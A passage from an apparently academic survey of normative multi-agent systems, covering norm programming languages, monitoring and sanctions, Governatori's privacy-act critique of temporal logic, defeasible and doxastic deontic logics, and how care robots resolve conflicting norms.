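| embark | None | On the train, ticket, fined |

Buying the ticket ends the violation, because the semantics derives the institutional facts afresh after each action. The fine remains, because it is a brute fact and no action removes it. A repeat offence would add nothing, because the fact "fined" is already in the state, which can contain it only once. In a larger program where tickets expire, a passenger with one fine could therefore avoid every later fare without further penalty.

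In step 4, a programming mistake can also make a sanction prevent an action instead of punishing it. If the starting facts explicitly included "not fined", the fine would contradict them, and the passenger would be unable to enter. A sanction that expelled the passenger from the platform would also block entry, because it would contradict the result of entering. Contradictory counts-as rules block actions too.

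Dastani and colleagues supply a logic for proving properties of these programs, for instance that entering without a ticket leads to a fine and that boarding without a ticket is impossible. Its published axioms need a repair because they contradict the program's initial state, in which a passenger without a ticket is outside. One axiom makes every action possible when its precondition holds, and another rules out *viol⊥*. The precondition of *embark* holds for anyone on the platform, so together the axioms imply that no ticketless passenger can be there. It follows that none can be outside either. Exempting actions that lead to *viol⊥* from the first axiom removes the contradiction.

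The language doesn't assume that agents can reason about the norms, which suits an open system. But it requires the institution to observe every external action and the programmer to have a reference to each agent's executable program, and Dastani and colleagues accept that their approach so far covers only closed systems. The language's norms concern single states and have no deadlines, so they can't directly require the search robot to report before it leaves a room.

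### Adding norms to an existing system

*Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) starts from a physical transition system, which describes what the agents are able to do, and treats a set of norms with deadlines as an update to it. Norms tend to change more often than the physical environment, and keeping the two separate lets a designer test several sets of norms on the same environment.

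Each norm has a condition, a required or forbidden state, a deadline and a sanction. The search robot's reporting norm could take this form:

- Condition: the robot has just surveyed room 1.
- Required state: the robot is sending its report.
- Deadline: the robot is in room 2.
- Sanction: *s1*

The norm comes into force when its condition becomes true, and stays in force until the robot obeys or violates it. The robot violates this obligation if it reaches the deadline before obeying. An agent violates a prohibition by reaching the forbidden state before the deadline. If the condition were "room 1 is surveyed", which stays true, the norm would come into force again after the report, and the robot would incur the sanction on leaving even though it had reported.

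A robot in room 2 may or may not have broken the norm, depending on how it got there. If the physical state records only the robot's position, the surveyed rooms and the latest action, a run with a report and a run without one can end in the same state. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the transition system into a tree, in which each node stands for one complete history. The update adds *s1* to every node where a violation of the reporting norm occurs. (Their printed formula for a violation contains a slip. Unless the norm's condition is true at that very moment, the formula requires the deadline to be both true and false there. The second requirement should cover only earlier states.)

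A special sanction atom, *san⊥*, marks violations of regimented norms, and the update deletes every run that contains it. This is stronger than the station's gate, which blocks only the last step. Suppose passengers could buy tickets only outside and, once on the platform, could only board. The station program would let a ticketless passenger enter and then get stuck. The update would delete every run in which that passenger entered, since all of them lead to the forbidden boarding. To achieve this in practice, an institution would have to look ahead, like the guards with bounded lookahead described earlier. Alechina and colleagues assume that regimentation leaves at least one run.

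The updated tree is a new system, and a designer can check its properties. Alechina and colleagues express them in an extension of computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL whose formulas can also refer to some run or every run from a state. Their operator E≤*Z* means "there is a run with sanctions of at most *Z*", where *Z* gives a limit for each sanction. Designers have two main uses for it:

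- E≤0 *eventually p* means that an agent can reach the desirable state *p* without any sanction. For the robot and "room 2 is surveyed", this is true, because the robot can report before it goes.
- ¬E≤*Z eventually q* means that no agent can reach the undesirable state *q* with sanctions of only *Z*.

The limit applies to the whole run, so a robot that finished its search without a sanction but could not avoid one afterwards would fail the first check.

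Checking such a formula for a single agent is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. It is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. Ordinary CTL formulas take only polynomial time to check. The difference comes from the norms' dependence on history. In the hardness proof, a run first assigns truth values to the variables of a logical formula and later evaluates the formula. The transition system does not record the assigned values, so norms keep them consistent by penalising any run that later gives a variable a different value.

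For several agents, Alechina and colleagues define a second logic, which can express that a group has a strategy for achieving a goal within a sanction limit, whatever the other agents do. They prove that checking its formulas is also in PSPACE. They also mention an algorithm for the case where several norms share a sanction, which runs in time polynomial in the size of the transition system and exponential only in the sanction limit. This algorithm could be much more practical for a large environment with few sanctions, but the paper omits it for lack of space.

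### When only some agents comply

An institution may be unable to regiment its norms or punish every breach. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, ask whether the norms still achieve their purpose when some agents ignore them. Their model is simpler than a normative update. Each transition belongs to one agent, and a normative system is a set of forbidden transitions. It must allow at least one transition from every state, so that compliance never halts the system. If a group of agents complies, the model deletes the group's forbidden transitions and keeps all others. The designer then checks whether an objective written in CTL holds in the remaining system.

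For example, robots A and B share one charger and take turns to act, starting with A. On its turn, a robot takes the charger if it is free. A robot that already has the charger can release it or keep it, but the norm forbids keeping it. The table shows which objectives hold, depending on which robots comply.

| Objective | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every run, each robot always gets the charger again | No | No | No | Yes |
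| On every run, B always gets the charger again | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| On some run, A takes the charger and keeps it forever | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Fair sharing depends on both robots, since either can prevent it by keeping the charger. B's access depends only on A, because B still has the charger if it refuses to release it.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a group *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever the group complies, regardless of who else does. A group is *necessary* if the objective holds only when all its members comply. For B's access, A alone is both sufficient and necessary. The last objective holds if only B complies but fails if A complies too, so B is not sufficient. This is why the definition of sufficiency has to mention compliance by others. Compliance removes runs, so more of it can make an objective fail if that objective requires some run to remain possible.

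They also define a norm's *resilience* as the number of defectors it can tolerate, whichever agents defect. For B's access, the resilience is zero because A might be the defector, although B's defection is harmless. In the paper's own example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and the norm requires each agent to release everything once it has all it needs. This norm tolerates no defectors, but if the agent that needs the printer and a PC leaves, it tolerates any one defector among the remaining three.

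Deciding whether a group is sufficient is coNP-complete in general, since there may be exponentially many larger groups to consider. For objectives that concern every run, such as fair sharing, it takes only polynomial time. Additional compliance can't harm these objectives, so it is enough to check the case where only the group complies. Designing a norm that works as long as a given reliable group complies is harder, under standard assumptions, than checking whether an existing norm does.

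The logic Norm Compliance CTL adds operators for "some group with property *P* can achieve this by complying" and "every group with property *P* can". A property can specify which agents are in the group and how many. In one safety case, for example, a plant won't overheat as long as at least one sensor and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown work. Engineers can write that condition as a property of groups and check whether it describes exactly the groups whose compliance is enough to prevent overheating.

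A related logic assumes that every agent complies but lets the norms vary. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues define obligation relative to a named normative system, so an act can be obligatory under one institution's rules but not under another's.

Forbidden transitions can't depend on history unless the states record it. To express the reporting norm this way, a designer would have to add something like the *waiting* atom to the robot's state. The model also leaves out monitoring and sanctions, so it can show that the charger norm depends on A but not how to make A comply.

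### What an agent has to know

An agent deciding whether to obey an institution needs to know which norms apply to it, what the sanctions are, and how likely the institution is to detect a breach. An N-2APL agent learns its norms and sanctions from the institution's messages, which Dybalova and colleagues' framework delivers through a shared data store. The agent then plans as if the institution will sanction every breach.

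Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, add the likelihood of detection. In their model, actions have uncertain results, and the institution detects violations of each norm with a fixed probability. An agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, based on its own estimate of that probability. In their example, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells, one of which is a no-parking cell. Stopping there earns 0.5 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does. With detection probability *p*, the expected reward for a stop is therefore

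0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*,

so parking illegally stops being profitable when *p* is about one third.

Meneguzzi and colleagues trained eleven agents with detection probabilities from 0 to 1 and then put them all in a world where the probability was 0.5. The agents that had learned to expect less detection received less reward than they expected, because they incurred more sanctions. The agents that expected more detection received what they expected and had no reason to change. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an institution could use this by monitoring newcomers closely and then monitoring them less once they have learned to comply.

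They also claim that the overcautious agents could have earned more by breaking the norm. Their figures don't support this, since an illegal stop at a detection probability of 0.5 is worth −0.25 on average, worse than the −0.04 for an ordinary cell. The institution would save money in this example only if it could let the true detection probability fall below about a third without the agents finding out. An agent that occasionally tested the norm would find out, and agents that shared their experiences might too.

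### Norms fitted to the monitor

A monitor may also be unable to distinguish a run that obeys the norm from one that breaks it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give the example of a 60 mph speed limit on a road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The only camera detects whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor can therefore detect a violation by a car at 80, but it can't distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70. It must return "undefined" for both, so it can never confirm that a car obeyed the limit.

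If the institution punishes drivers when its cameras can't determine whether they broke the norm, it fines some who are innocent. Better cameras may cost too much. Alechina and colleagues instead weaken the norm until the monitor can judge every run, while requiring that every violation of the new norm also violates the original. The institution then misses some violations of the original norm but never punishes an agent that complied with it.

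The new norm is built from the questions that the monitor can answer. For a prohibition, the condition and the forbidden state are narrowed to cases where the monitor can be certain that the original description applies. The deadline is widened to include every case where it might have passed, so the prohibition ends early if there is doubt. In the road example, the forbidden state "travelling at 70 or 80" narrows to "travelling at 80". For an obligation, the required state is widened, so an agent counts as compliant if it might have done its duty, and the condition and the deadline are narrowed.

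Alechina and colleagues prove that the resulting norm is optimal, because any other norm that meets the same condition misses at least as many violations. Constructing this norm can take exponential time. They show that the construction is at least as hard as finding an interpolant, a formula that links two others using only their shared vocabulary. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long.

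The guarantee against unfair punishment depends on the monitor's observations being correct, even if they are incomplete. In a survey of norm monitoring, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish work that makes this assumption from work in which monitors can be wrong. If the camera sometimes reads 60 as 80, careful drivers can be punished even under the weakened norm.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. This would remove the advantage that Meneguzzi and colleagues want the institution to exploit, and it means that an agent that cares only about sanctions will drive at 70. Another example from Alechina and colleagues is a university norm requiring lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but not whether the feedback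 is good. An agent that sends a grade and some filler passes the check, but a student would say it had not complied. An agent that wants to comply with the original norm therefore can't define compliance by the institution's verdict.

### Who does the enforcing

A central institution may be too slow or expensive for a large system. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the agents monitor one another. Agents pay fees in an internal currency to use the system's services, and these fees fund rewards for monitoring, so the system doesn't bear the cost.

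In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) also have agents impose sanctions. In the station program, a sanction follows automatically from a violation. Yan and colleagues instead write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions, which can allow for circumstances that an automatic fine ignores. In their example, Alice has three seconds to do something and incurs a fine if she fails, unless she is in an emergency. The fine then creates an obligation for Bob to collect it within two seconds. Bob can break that obligation too, and the penalty is removal from the system. Somebody still has to remove Bob, so the chain has to end either with an agent that others trust or with a sanction that the system carries out automatically.

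*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring behaviour from assessing what kind of disobedience it is. The institution it describes punishes trolls and excludes them from reforming the norms. It also punishes some other disobedient agents, but records their breaches as a sign that the norm may need reform. To tell these agents apart, the institution has to infer their reasons from their observable behaviour, which is harder than checking whether a passenger has a ticket.

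## Can temporal logic express norms?

Temporal logic has mature verification tools. A model checker searches all of a system's reachable states for a run that violates a temporal formula, and engineers use such tools on large hardware and software systems. If norms can be written as temporal formulas, the same tools can check agents for compliance. Governatori suspects that this success is one reason so many researchers write norms in LTL. He argues that they have neglected to ask whether LTL represents norms correctly, and he offers his fictional privacy act as a counterexample.

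### The privacy act

The act has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines the two kinds of information so that they do not overlap. Four letters stand for the relevant facts: *A* means that a company collects personal information, *B* that it destroys this information unread, *C* that a court order authorises the collection, and *D* that the company collects medical information. Governatori classifies the possible situations as follows.

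| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| *C* | Compliant, whatever the company collects |
| No *C*, no *A*, no *D* | Compliant |
| No *C*, but *A* and *B* | Compensated violation |
| No *C*, *A* without *B* | Not compliant |
| No *C*, but *D* | Not compliant |

A situation can match more than one row. Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses collecting the personal information, but it doesn't mean the company was ever permitted to collect it. Section 3 therefore still forbids collecting the medical information, and the act provides no remedy for that. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. His critics accept this verdict too, but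 they disagree with him about whether it can be derived in LTL.

### Four formulas and an illegal run

Governatori treats a prohibition as a maintenance obligation, so "*A* is forbidden" becomes *always ¬A*. In the traditional scheme, an act is permitted if it is not forbidden. The negation of *always ¬A* is *eventually A*, so "*A* is permitted" becomes "*A* eventually happens".

The compensation needs more work. A direct translation would be "if *always ¬A*, and *A*, then *B*", but its condition can never be true, because "always" includes the present. Governatori therefore gives his compensation operator ⊗ a temporal meaning. From a given state, *p* ⊗ *q* is true of a run if either

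- *p* is true in every state from there on, or
- *p* is false in some state from there on, and *q* is true in that state or a later one.

The act then becomes four formulas, which have to be true in every state of a run:

- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- N2: *C* → *eventually A*
- N3: *always ¬A* → *always ¬D*
- N4: *eventually A* → *eventually D*

In the disputed run, no court order ever exists. The company does *A* and *D* in state 1 and *B* in state 2, and nothing relevant happens afterwards. N1 is true because *B* follows *A*. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true in state 1 because its condition is false there, and true later because the company collects nothing more. N4 is true in state 1 because both collections happen, and true later because neither does. The run satisfies all four formulas, although the company collects medical information illegally.

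The formulas also give wrong answers in simpler cases.

| Run | Legal status | N1–N4 |
|---|---|---|
| No order, nothing collected | Compliant | All true |
| No order, personal information collected and destroyed unread | Compensated | N4 false |
| The same, with medical information collected too | Not compliant | All true |
| Order in force, nothing collected | Compliant | N2 false |

Under N2, a company that obtains a court order has to use it. N3 and N4 together make *eventually A* and *eventually D* equivalent, so a company must collect both kinds of information or neither. Governatori mentions this equivalence in a footnote and calls it harmless for his purpose. But it means that a company that has collected and destroyed personal information fails the check, and would have passed if it had also collected medical information.

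### Three formulas that classify every run

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply that the translation is at fault. Being permitted to do something is different from being about to do it, so N2 and N4 don't mean what sections 1 and 3 mean. N3 is supposed to forbid *D* whenever *A* is forbidden, but once *A* happens, N3's condition is false and N3 no longer restricts *D*.

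They write one formula for each kind of run instead:

- *Fully compliant*: always (*C* or (¬*C* and ¬*A* and ¬*D*))
- *Compensated*: eventually (¬*C* and *A*), and always ((¬*C* and *A*) → eventually *B*), and always (¬*C* → ¬*D*)
- *Violating*: eventually (¬*C* and (*D* or (*A* and not eventually *B*)))

Alechina and colleagues state without proof that every run satisfies exactly one of these. The proof is short:

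1. The violating formula is false exactly when, in every state without a court order, *D* is false and *B* follows any *A*. These are the last two conditions of the compensated formula.
2. If such a run contains at least one *A* without an order, the first condition is true as well, and the run is compensated.
3. If it contains none, then every state without an order has neither *A* nor *D*, and the run is fully compliant.
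4. A fully compliant run can't belong to another class, because both of the others require an *A* or a *D* without an order.

The disputed run is violating, because in state 1 there is no order and *D* is true. It meets the first two conditions for a compensated run but not the third. The LTL classification therefore matches the lawyers' verdict.

The formulas still simplify the act. Alechina and colleagues say that *B* would be better expressed as "not read until destroyed", and that a real law would set a time limit. The formulas also don't link a destruction to a particular collection. A company that illegally collects one file on Monday and another on Tuesday, and destroys only one of them on Wednesday, counts as having compensated for both. Separate atoms for each file would fix this for a known list of files. For an unlimited number of files, no LTL formula can require a separate destruction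 for each collection, because LTL can't count without limit. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) deals with a similar problem for recurring obligations, where each violation has to be matched with its deadline. It extends CTL*, which includes both LTL and CTL, and labels each violation with the time it occurred.

### What the reply leaves open

Governatori had already conceded part of this. He concluded that the paradox shows only that one formalisation fails, and that LTL itself might be able to represent the act. Alechina and colleagues are replying as much to others as to him, because they say his paper is often cited as an argument against temporal logic for norms in general. He has encouraged that use himself. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) make the same case against using LTL to check business processes, again with an example where its result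 conflicts with the legal understanding of the norms. In a later keynote, Governatori still argued that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

He had also anticipated something like the three formulas. He wrote that one could construct formulas from all the runs of a system that obey the norms. He considered this useless because people would first have to work out for themselves which norms hold when, and because checking the system against formulas derived from it would always succeed.

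The second reason doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues. They derived their formulas from the act, without reference to any particular system, so an agent can fail the check. But the first reason partly applies. Section 3 depends on whether the company is permitted to collect personal information, and the three formulas don't represent that permission. They include only the court order, because a person worked out that only a court order can give permission.

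Governatori defends *eventually A* as the formula for permission, arguing that it follows from the usual definition of permission and that LTL has no permissions without it. It does follow if a prohibition means that the act never happens. But that reading of prohibition is wrong, because it makes every breach a contradiction. The title of his paper, *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, summarizes the objection to N2 well.

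LTL can represent permissions in another way, with extra atoms. Let *PA* be true when collecting personal information is permitted, and *PD* when collecting medical information is. Then sections 1 and 3 include:

- always (*PA* ↔ *C*)
- always (*PD* ↔ *PA*)

A run breaks section 3 if it satisfies *eventually (D and ¬PD)*, as the disputed run does. The second formula expresses the link between the two permissions without mentioning court orders, so permissions can have their own formulas in LTL. The extra atoms record something about the norms in the state, much as *waiting* did for the search robot.

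Governatori has a deeper argument that doesn't depend on N1 to N4. Some logics count an act as permitted if it happens in at least one legal situation. A situation with a compensated violation is still legal, though less than ideal. *A* happens in such a situation without a court order, so these logics would permit *A*, and section 3 would then permit *D*. The paradox therefore also arises in standard deontic logic, and Governatori conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission in this way. He adds that confirming this would require examining the existing logics.

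The conjecture matters for temporal logics that have permission operators. Normative Temporal Logic, for instance, replaces CTL's "every run" and "some run" with obligation and permission, according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025). CTL suits permissions better than LTL in one respect, because a permission concerns the alternatives open to an agent, and an LTL formula describes one run at a time. But a designer who counted compensated runs as legal would get Governatori's paradox. The classification by Alechina and colleagues suggests a way to avoid the paradox. An act would count as permitted only if it happens in a *fully compliant* run, which would rule out *A* without a court order because no fully compliant run contains it.

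### Adding an exception

Suppose parliament adds a fourth section, which permits collecting personal information in an emergency, *E*. Section 3 then permits collecting medical information in an emergency too.

In the three formulas, the drafter has to replace *C* with "*C* or *E*" in six places. With the extra atoms, the drafter only has to change *PA* ↔ *C* to *PA* ↔ (*C* or *E*). Both versions still require rewriting an existing formula, and no better choice of LTL formulas would avoid this. If a run complies when it satisfies every formula in a set, adding a formula can never make an illegal run legal, which is what an exception has to do. The same is true of any monotonic logic, where new premises never cancel old conclusions. A new prohibition can be added without rewriting a formula, since it only has to exclude runs.

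Six replacements are easy to make, but an exception can also change the structure of the formulas. If the emergency section covered only medical information, the drafter would have to find out which occurrences of *C* came from section 3. The fully compliant formula uses *C* for both kinds of information at once, so it would have to become

always ((*C* or ¬*A*) and (*C* or *E* or ¬*D*)).

A careful person can do this by hand for two prohibitions, but it would be much harder for something as long as the telecommunications code in Governatori's trial.

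In defeasible logic, the original act takes four rules:

1. ⇒ forbidden *A* ⊗ obligatory *B*
2. *C* ⇒ permitted *A*
3. ⇒ forbidden *D*
4. permitted *A* ⇒ permitted *D*

Rule 2 is superior to rule 1, and rule 4 is superior to rule 3. Here ⊗ has its original meaning from Governatori's contract language.

In the disputed run there is no court order, so rule 2 doesn't apply and *A* is forbidden. The company violates this prohibition and compensates by destroying the information. The logic never derives a permission for *A*, so rule 4 doesn't apply either and *D* stays forbidden. The company has violated that prohibition without a remedy. With a court order, rule 2 would defeat rule 1, and the resulting permission would let rule 4 defeat rule 3.

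The emergency section becomes a fifth rule, *E* ⇒ permitted *A*, which is declared superior to rule 1. Rule 4, unchanged, extends the permission to medical information. If the section covered only medical information, the new rule would be *E* ⇒ permitted *D*, superior to rule 3.

The drawback of this convenience is that a reader can't tell from rule 1 alone when collecting personal information is forbidden. The formula *PA* ↔ (*C* or *E*) states all the conditions in one place, so an auditor might well prefer it, though a drafter might prefer the rules.

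Temporal logic can also be non-monotonic. Baral and Zhao's *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* extends LTL so that an agent's designer can add exceptions to a goal later. For example, an agent might start with the goal of always keeping *p* true and later learn that *p* may be false under certain conditions. Its language requires the designer to declare in advance whether exceptions will be strong or weak. The language in *Non-Monotonic Temporal Logics That Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (2008) removes that requirement and allows exceptions to exceptions. Both languages are for goals, but the emergency section needs the same kind of revision.

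### Comparing formalisms by type of norm

Testing LTL on one small act isn't enough to judge how well it expresses norms in general. A fairer test would check which formalisms can express each type of norm on an agreed list. Hashmi and Governatori offer the classification of punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations for this purpose, since the classification doesn't depend on any particular formalism.

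Roshankish and Fornara write in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms* that researchers on normative multi-agent systems have no agreed list of norm types, and that papers presenting a model of norms usually don't state which types it can't express. They propose a list and use it to compare three models: their own T-Norm; OWL-POLAR, a research language for policies; and ODRL, a web standard for policies about digital goods. One of their example norms requires anyone who drives into Milan's restricted traffic zone between 7:30 and 19:30 to pay 5 euros by midnight. Another forbids Italian libraries from lending a DVD for two years after its release.

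| Type of norm | T-Norm | OWL-POLAR | ODRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event triggers it and determines its deadline (Milan) | Yes | No | No |
| A state of affairs triggers it ("while there is a fire risk") | Only through an event that brings the state about | Yes | Yes |
| Once triggered, it binds a whole group of agents (libraries) | Yes | No | No |

Roshankish and Fornara don't put LTL through this comparison. They remark only that approaches based on LTL have difficulty in reasoning automatically about how a norm changes from activated to fulfilled or violated. This seems too strong, because van Riemsdijk and colleagues' auxiliary atoms track a norm in just this way. For a single car, the Milan rule is also easy to write in LTL:

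always (*enter* → (¬*midnight* until *pay*)).

LTL has no variables, so every car needs its own copy of the formula. If a car enters twice in one day, a single payment after the second entry satisfies the formula for both entries. The T-Norm version avoids this because it records which entry each payment is for.

The comparison also omits the types of norm that Governatori and his critics disagree about. Roshankish and Fornara leave permissions and other exceptions to future work, although T-Norm has them. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) describes the original design, in which permissions inhibit prohibitions and exemptions inhibit obligations. A fixed procedure translates every norm and exception into rules that a program can run.

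In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) use LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end, and train learning agents to minimise penalties for violations. They report that the method handles benchmark cases that include exceptions, as well as contrary-to-duty obligations and temporal obligations. Like the work of Alechina and colleagues, this is evidence that a person who understands a set of norms can find temporal formulas for it.

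### A translation with a bound on size

Most of the dispute would be settled by a general translation that turns any set of rules with permissions, exceptions and compensations into LTL formulas that classify runs correctly. Lawyers could then edit the rules, and a program could update the formulas after each change for use in a model checker. The translation would need a proven bound on the size of the formulas, because if they grew exponentially with the number of rules, they would be too large to use for a long legal code.

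Simple versions of this already exist. SLEEC, a language for social, legal and ethical requirements, has rules of the form "when this happens, then respond like this", with "unless" for exceptions and "otherwise" for fallbacks. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a normal form for SLEEC that replaces every "unless" with equivalent propositional logic.

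*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to a general translation. Its logic, DeoTEL, adds obligations, prohibitions and explicit permissions to a temporal form of answer set programming. In DeoTEL, a defeasible prohibition applies unless the act is explicitly permitted, so the emergency section would add one rule, "always (*E* → permitted *A*)", without changing the old rules.

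DeoTEL represents lasting duties with a special atom called a *repeater*. The repeater imposes a duty in each state where it is true, and it stays true from one state to the next until a deadline passes or another rule cancels it. In one of the paper's examples, a person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. One rule compensates for a breach by requiring a fine by the end of the month, another cancels the quarantine when a lockdown ends, and a permission to leave in an emergency overrides the duty to stay.

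No polynomial-time procedure can translate all of DeoTEL into LTL. Soldà and colleagues show that deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take memory exponential in the size of the theory. For LTL, polynomial memory is always enough. A polynomial-time translation would make polynomial memory enough for DeoTEL too, which is known to be impossible. The difficulty comes from the temporal logic that DeoTEL extends rather than from the norms, because that logic can express planning problems where the agent doesn't fully know its initial state.

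Soldà and colleagues do give a polynomial-size LTL encoding for a smaller part of the language. In this fragment, a rule may not derive a conclusion about one state from a later state or have alternative conclusions, and conclusions may not support one another in a circle. They report that the fragment still covers all the examples in their paper. The encoding uses *completion*, which makes a conclusion true exactly when the conditions of at least one of the rules for it are true. From the rules "*C* → permitted *A*" and "*E* → permitted *A*", completion produces *PA* ↔ (*C* or *E*), the formula that the drafter of the privacy act had to rewrite by hand.

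This answers much of the objection about exceptions, at least for norms that fit the fragment. It doesn't cover Governatori's own language, which ranks rules and allows chains of compensations. A polynomial translation of that language looks feasible for rules without variables. Defeasible logic can derive the obligations in a single state in linear time, so a polynomial number of auxiliary atoms should be enough to reproduce each derivation in LTL. Someone would still have to prove this for rules that combine rankings, compensations and deadlines, and then test whether a model checker can handle the formulas for a real legal code.

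## When norms conflict or the agent's beliefs are wrong

A care robot is subject to two norms. The patient's family wants it to leave the room immediately when they enter, and the physician wants it to hold a device immediately on request. The norms conflict when the family enters just as the physician makes the request. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use this case to argue that halting is a poor way to comply. The case also distinguishes the four readings of a norm.

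| Norms read as | What the robot does | Norms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal formulas | Stops | Both, in the eyes of the people in the room |
| Defeasible rules with no priority | Anything, including nothing | None |
| Costs | Commits the cheaper breach | One |
| Institutional rules | Whatever it prefers, followed by a sanction | At least one |

### Two orders at once

As step rules, the norms are "family present → next *leave*" and "device requested → next *hold*". The robot performs one action at a time, so no step satisfies both rules and it stops. It complies weakly but not strongly. By stopping beside the bed, it fails both the family and the physician, when it could have satisfied one of them.

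In Governatori's defeasible logic, someone first has to state that the two duties exclude each other, with rules that forbid holding when the family is present and forbid leaving when the physician has asked. If neither side is superior, the logic derives no duty to leave and no duty to hold. A robot that freezes then violates neither norm, although it violates both under the temporal reading. If the hospital declares the physician's rules superior, the robot has to hold the device.

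A robot that weighs norm violations against each other needs a numerical penalty for each. The numbers in this section are invented. Breaking the leave norm carries a penalty of 5, and breaking the hold norm carries a penalty of 3. The total penalty is therefore 3 for leaving, 5 for holding, and 8 for doing neither, so the robot leaves. N-2APL's scheduler would also choose to leave, provided the sanction for staying ranks higher than the sanction for breaking the hold norm.

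An institution leaves the choice to the robot. If it observes a robot in the room with the family, or a device that nobody is holding, it imposes the sanction for that violation. Here the robot can't avoid both sanctions, so a fine shows only that the norms conflicted. Regimenting both norms would be worse, because it would block every option, including waiting.

All of this assumes the robot knows who came in. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues require each state of the agent to make every basic statement either true or false, so their robot can't be unsure. It can still be wrong, for example if it mistakes a nurse for the patient's daughter.

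### Norms that depend on beliefs

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) defines what norms mean for agents whose beliefs may be incomplete or false. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) In its small underlying language, an obligation or prohibition applies to a single item, such as *leave*, never to a combination such as "leave or hold". This restriction comes partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school that understood each command as having a single goal.

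The restriction makes "It is obligatory to leave" behave like any other true-or-false statement, so ordinary propositional reasoning is enough. The restriction also blocks Ross's paradox, in which the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Unlike standard deontic logic, this language allows the same act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

A conditional norm has the form O(*leave* | *family*), "leaving is obligatory given that family is present". When the condition is true, the plain obligation to leave follows. This inference is called factual detachment. The designer supplies the conditional norm as a separate statement because an ordinary "if" would be true whenever no family is present. A norm can also depend on another norm, for example by requiring that smoking be forbidden wherever drinking is.

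Engesser and Ciabattoni add beliefs by using a set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of these worlds, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one. The agent's beliefs are consistent and the agent is aware of them, but they may be false.

The condition of a norm can mention beliefs. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a car may need to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but a cyclist may be there. A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist can move under the norm "Don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist", but not under "Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist".

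Agents can have beliefs about norms too. If nobody has told the care robot about the family's rule, the robot can have a duty to leave without believing it has one.

### Minimising weighted violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni then define an optimisation problem for an agent that may be unable to obey every norm. A problem consists of:

- the facts, norms and beliefs that the agent's decision can't change;
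- the decisions open to the agent, with any limits on combining them;
- the norms that count, each with a positive whole number as its weight.

A decision violates a conditional obligation if the norm exists, its condition is true, and what it requires is false. The cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates.

The *objective* cost depends on the actual facts. The *subjective* cost is the highest cost among the situations the agent considers possible. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and they rule out a simple average because the situations may not be equally likely.

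In their car example, failing to move right for an emergency vehicle carries a penalty of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there carries a penalty of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist. Staying put is subjectively optimal because its penalty is certain to be 1, while moving could incur a penalty of 2. If there is no cyclist, moving is objectively optimal because it incurs no penalty.

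The care robot has a false belief rather than a missing one. It believes the visitor is family, but she is a nurse. The robot does know that the physician has asked it to hold the device. The last two rows of the table reword the norms so that their conditions concern the robot's beliefs, for example "leave if you believe that family is present".

| Conditions concern | Measure | Cost of leaving | Cost of holding |
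|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Subjective | 3 | 5 |
| The facts | Objective | 3 | 0 |
| The robot's beliefs | Subjective | 3 | 5 |
| The robot's beliefs | Objective | 3 | 5 |

When the norms concern the facts, the robot leaves even though holding would have broken no norm, but when they concern its beliefs, leaving is optimal on both measures.

### When the two measures agree

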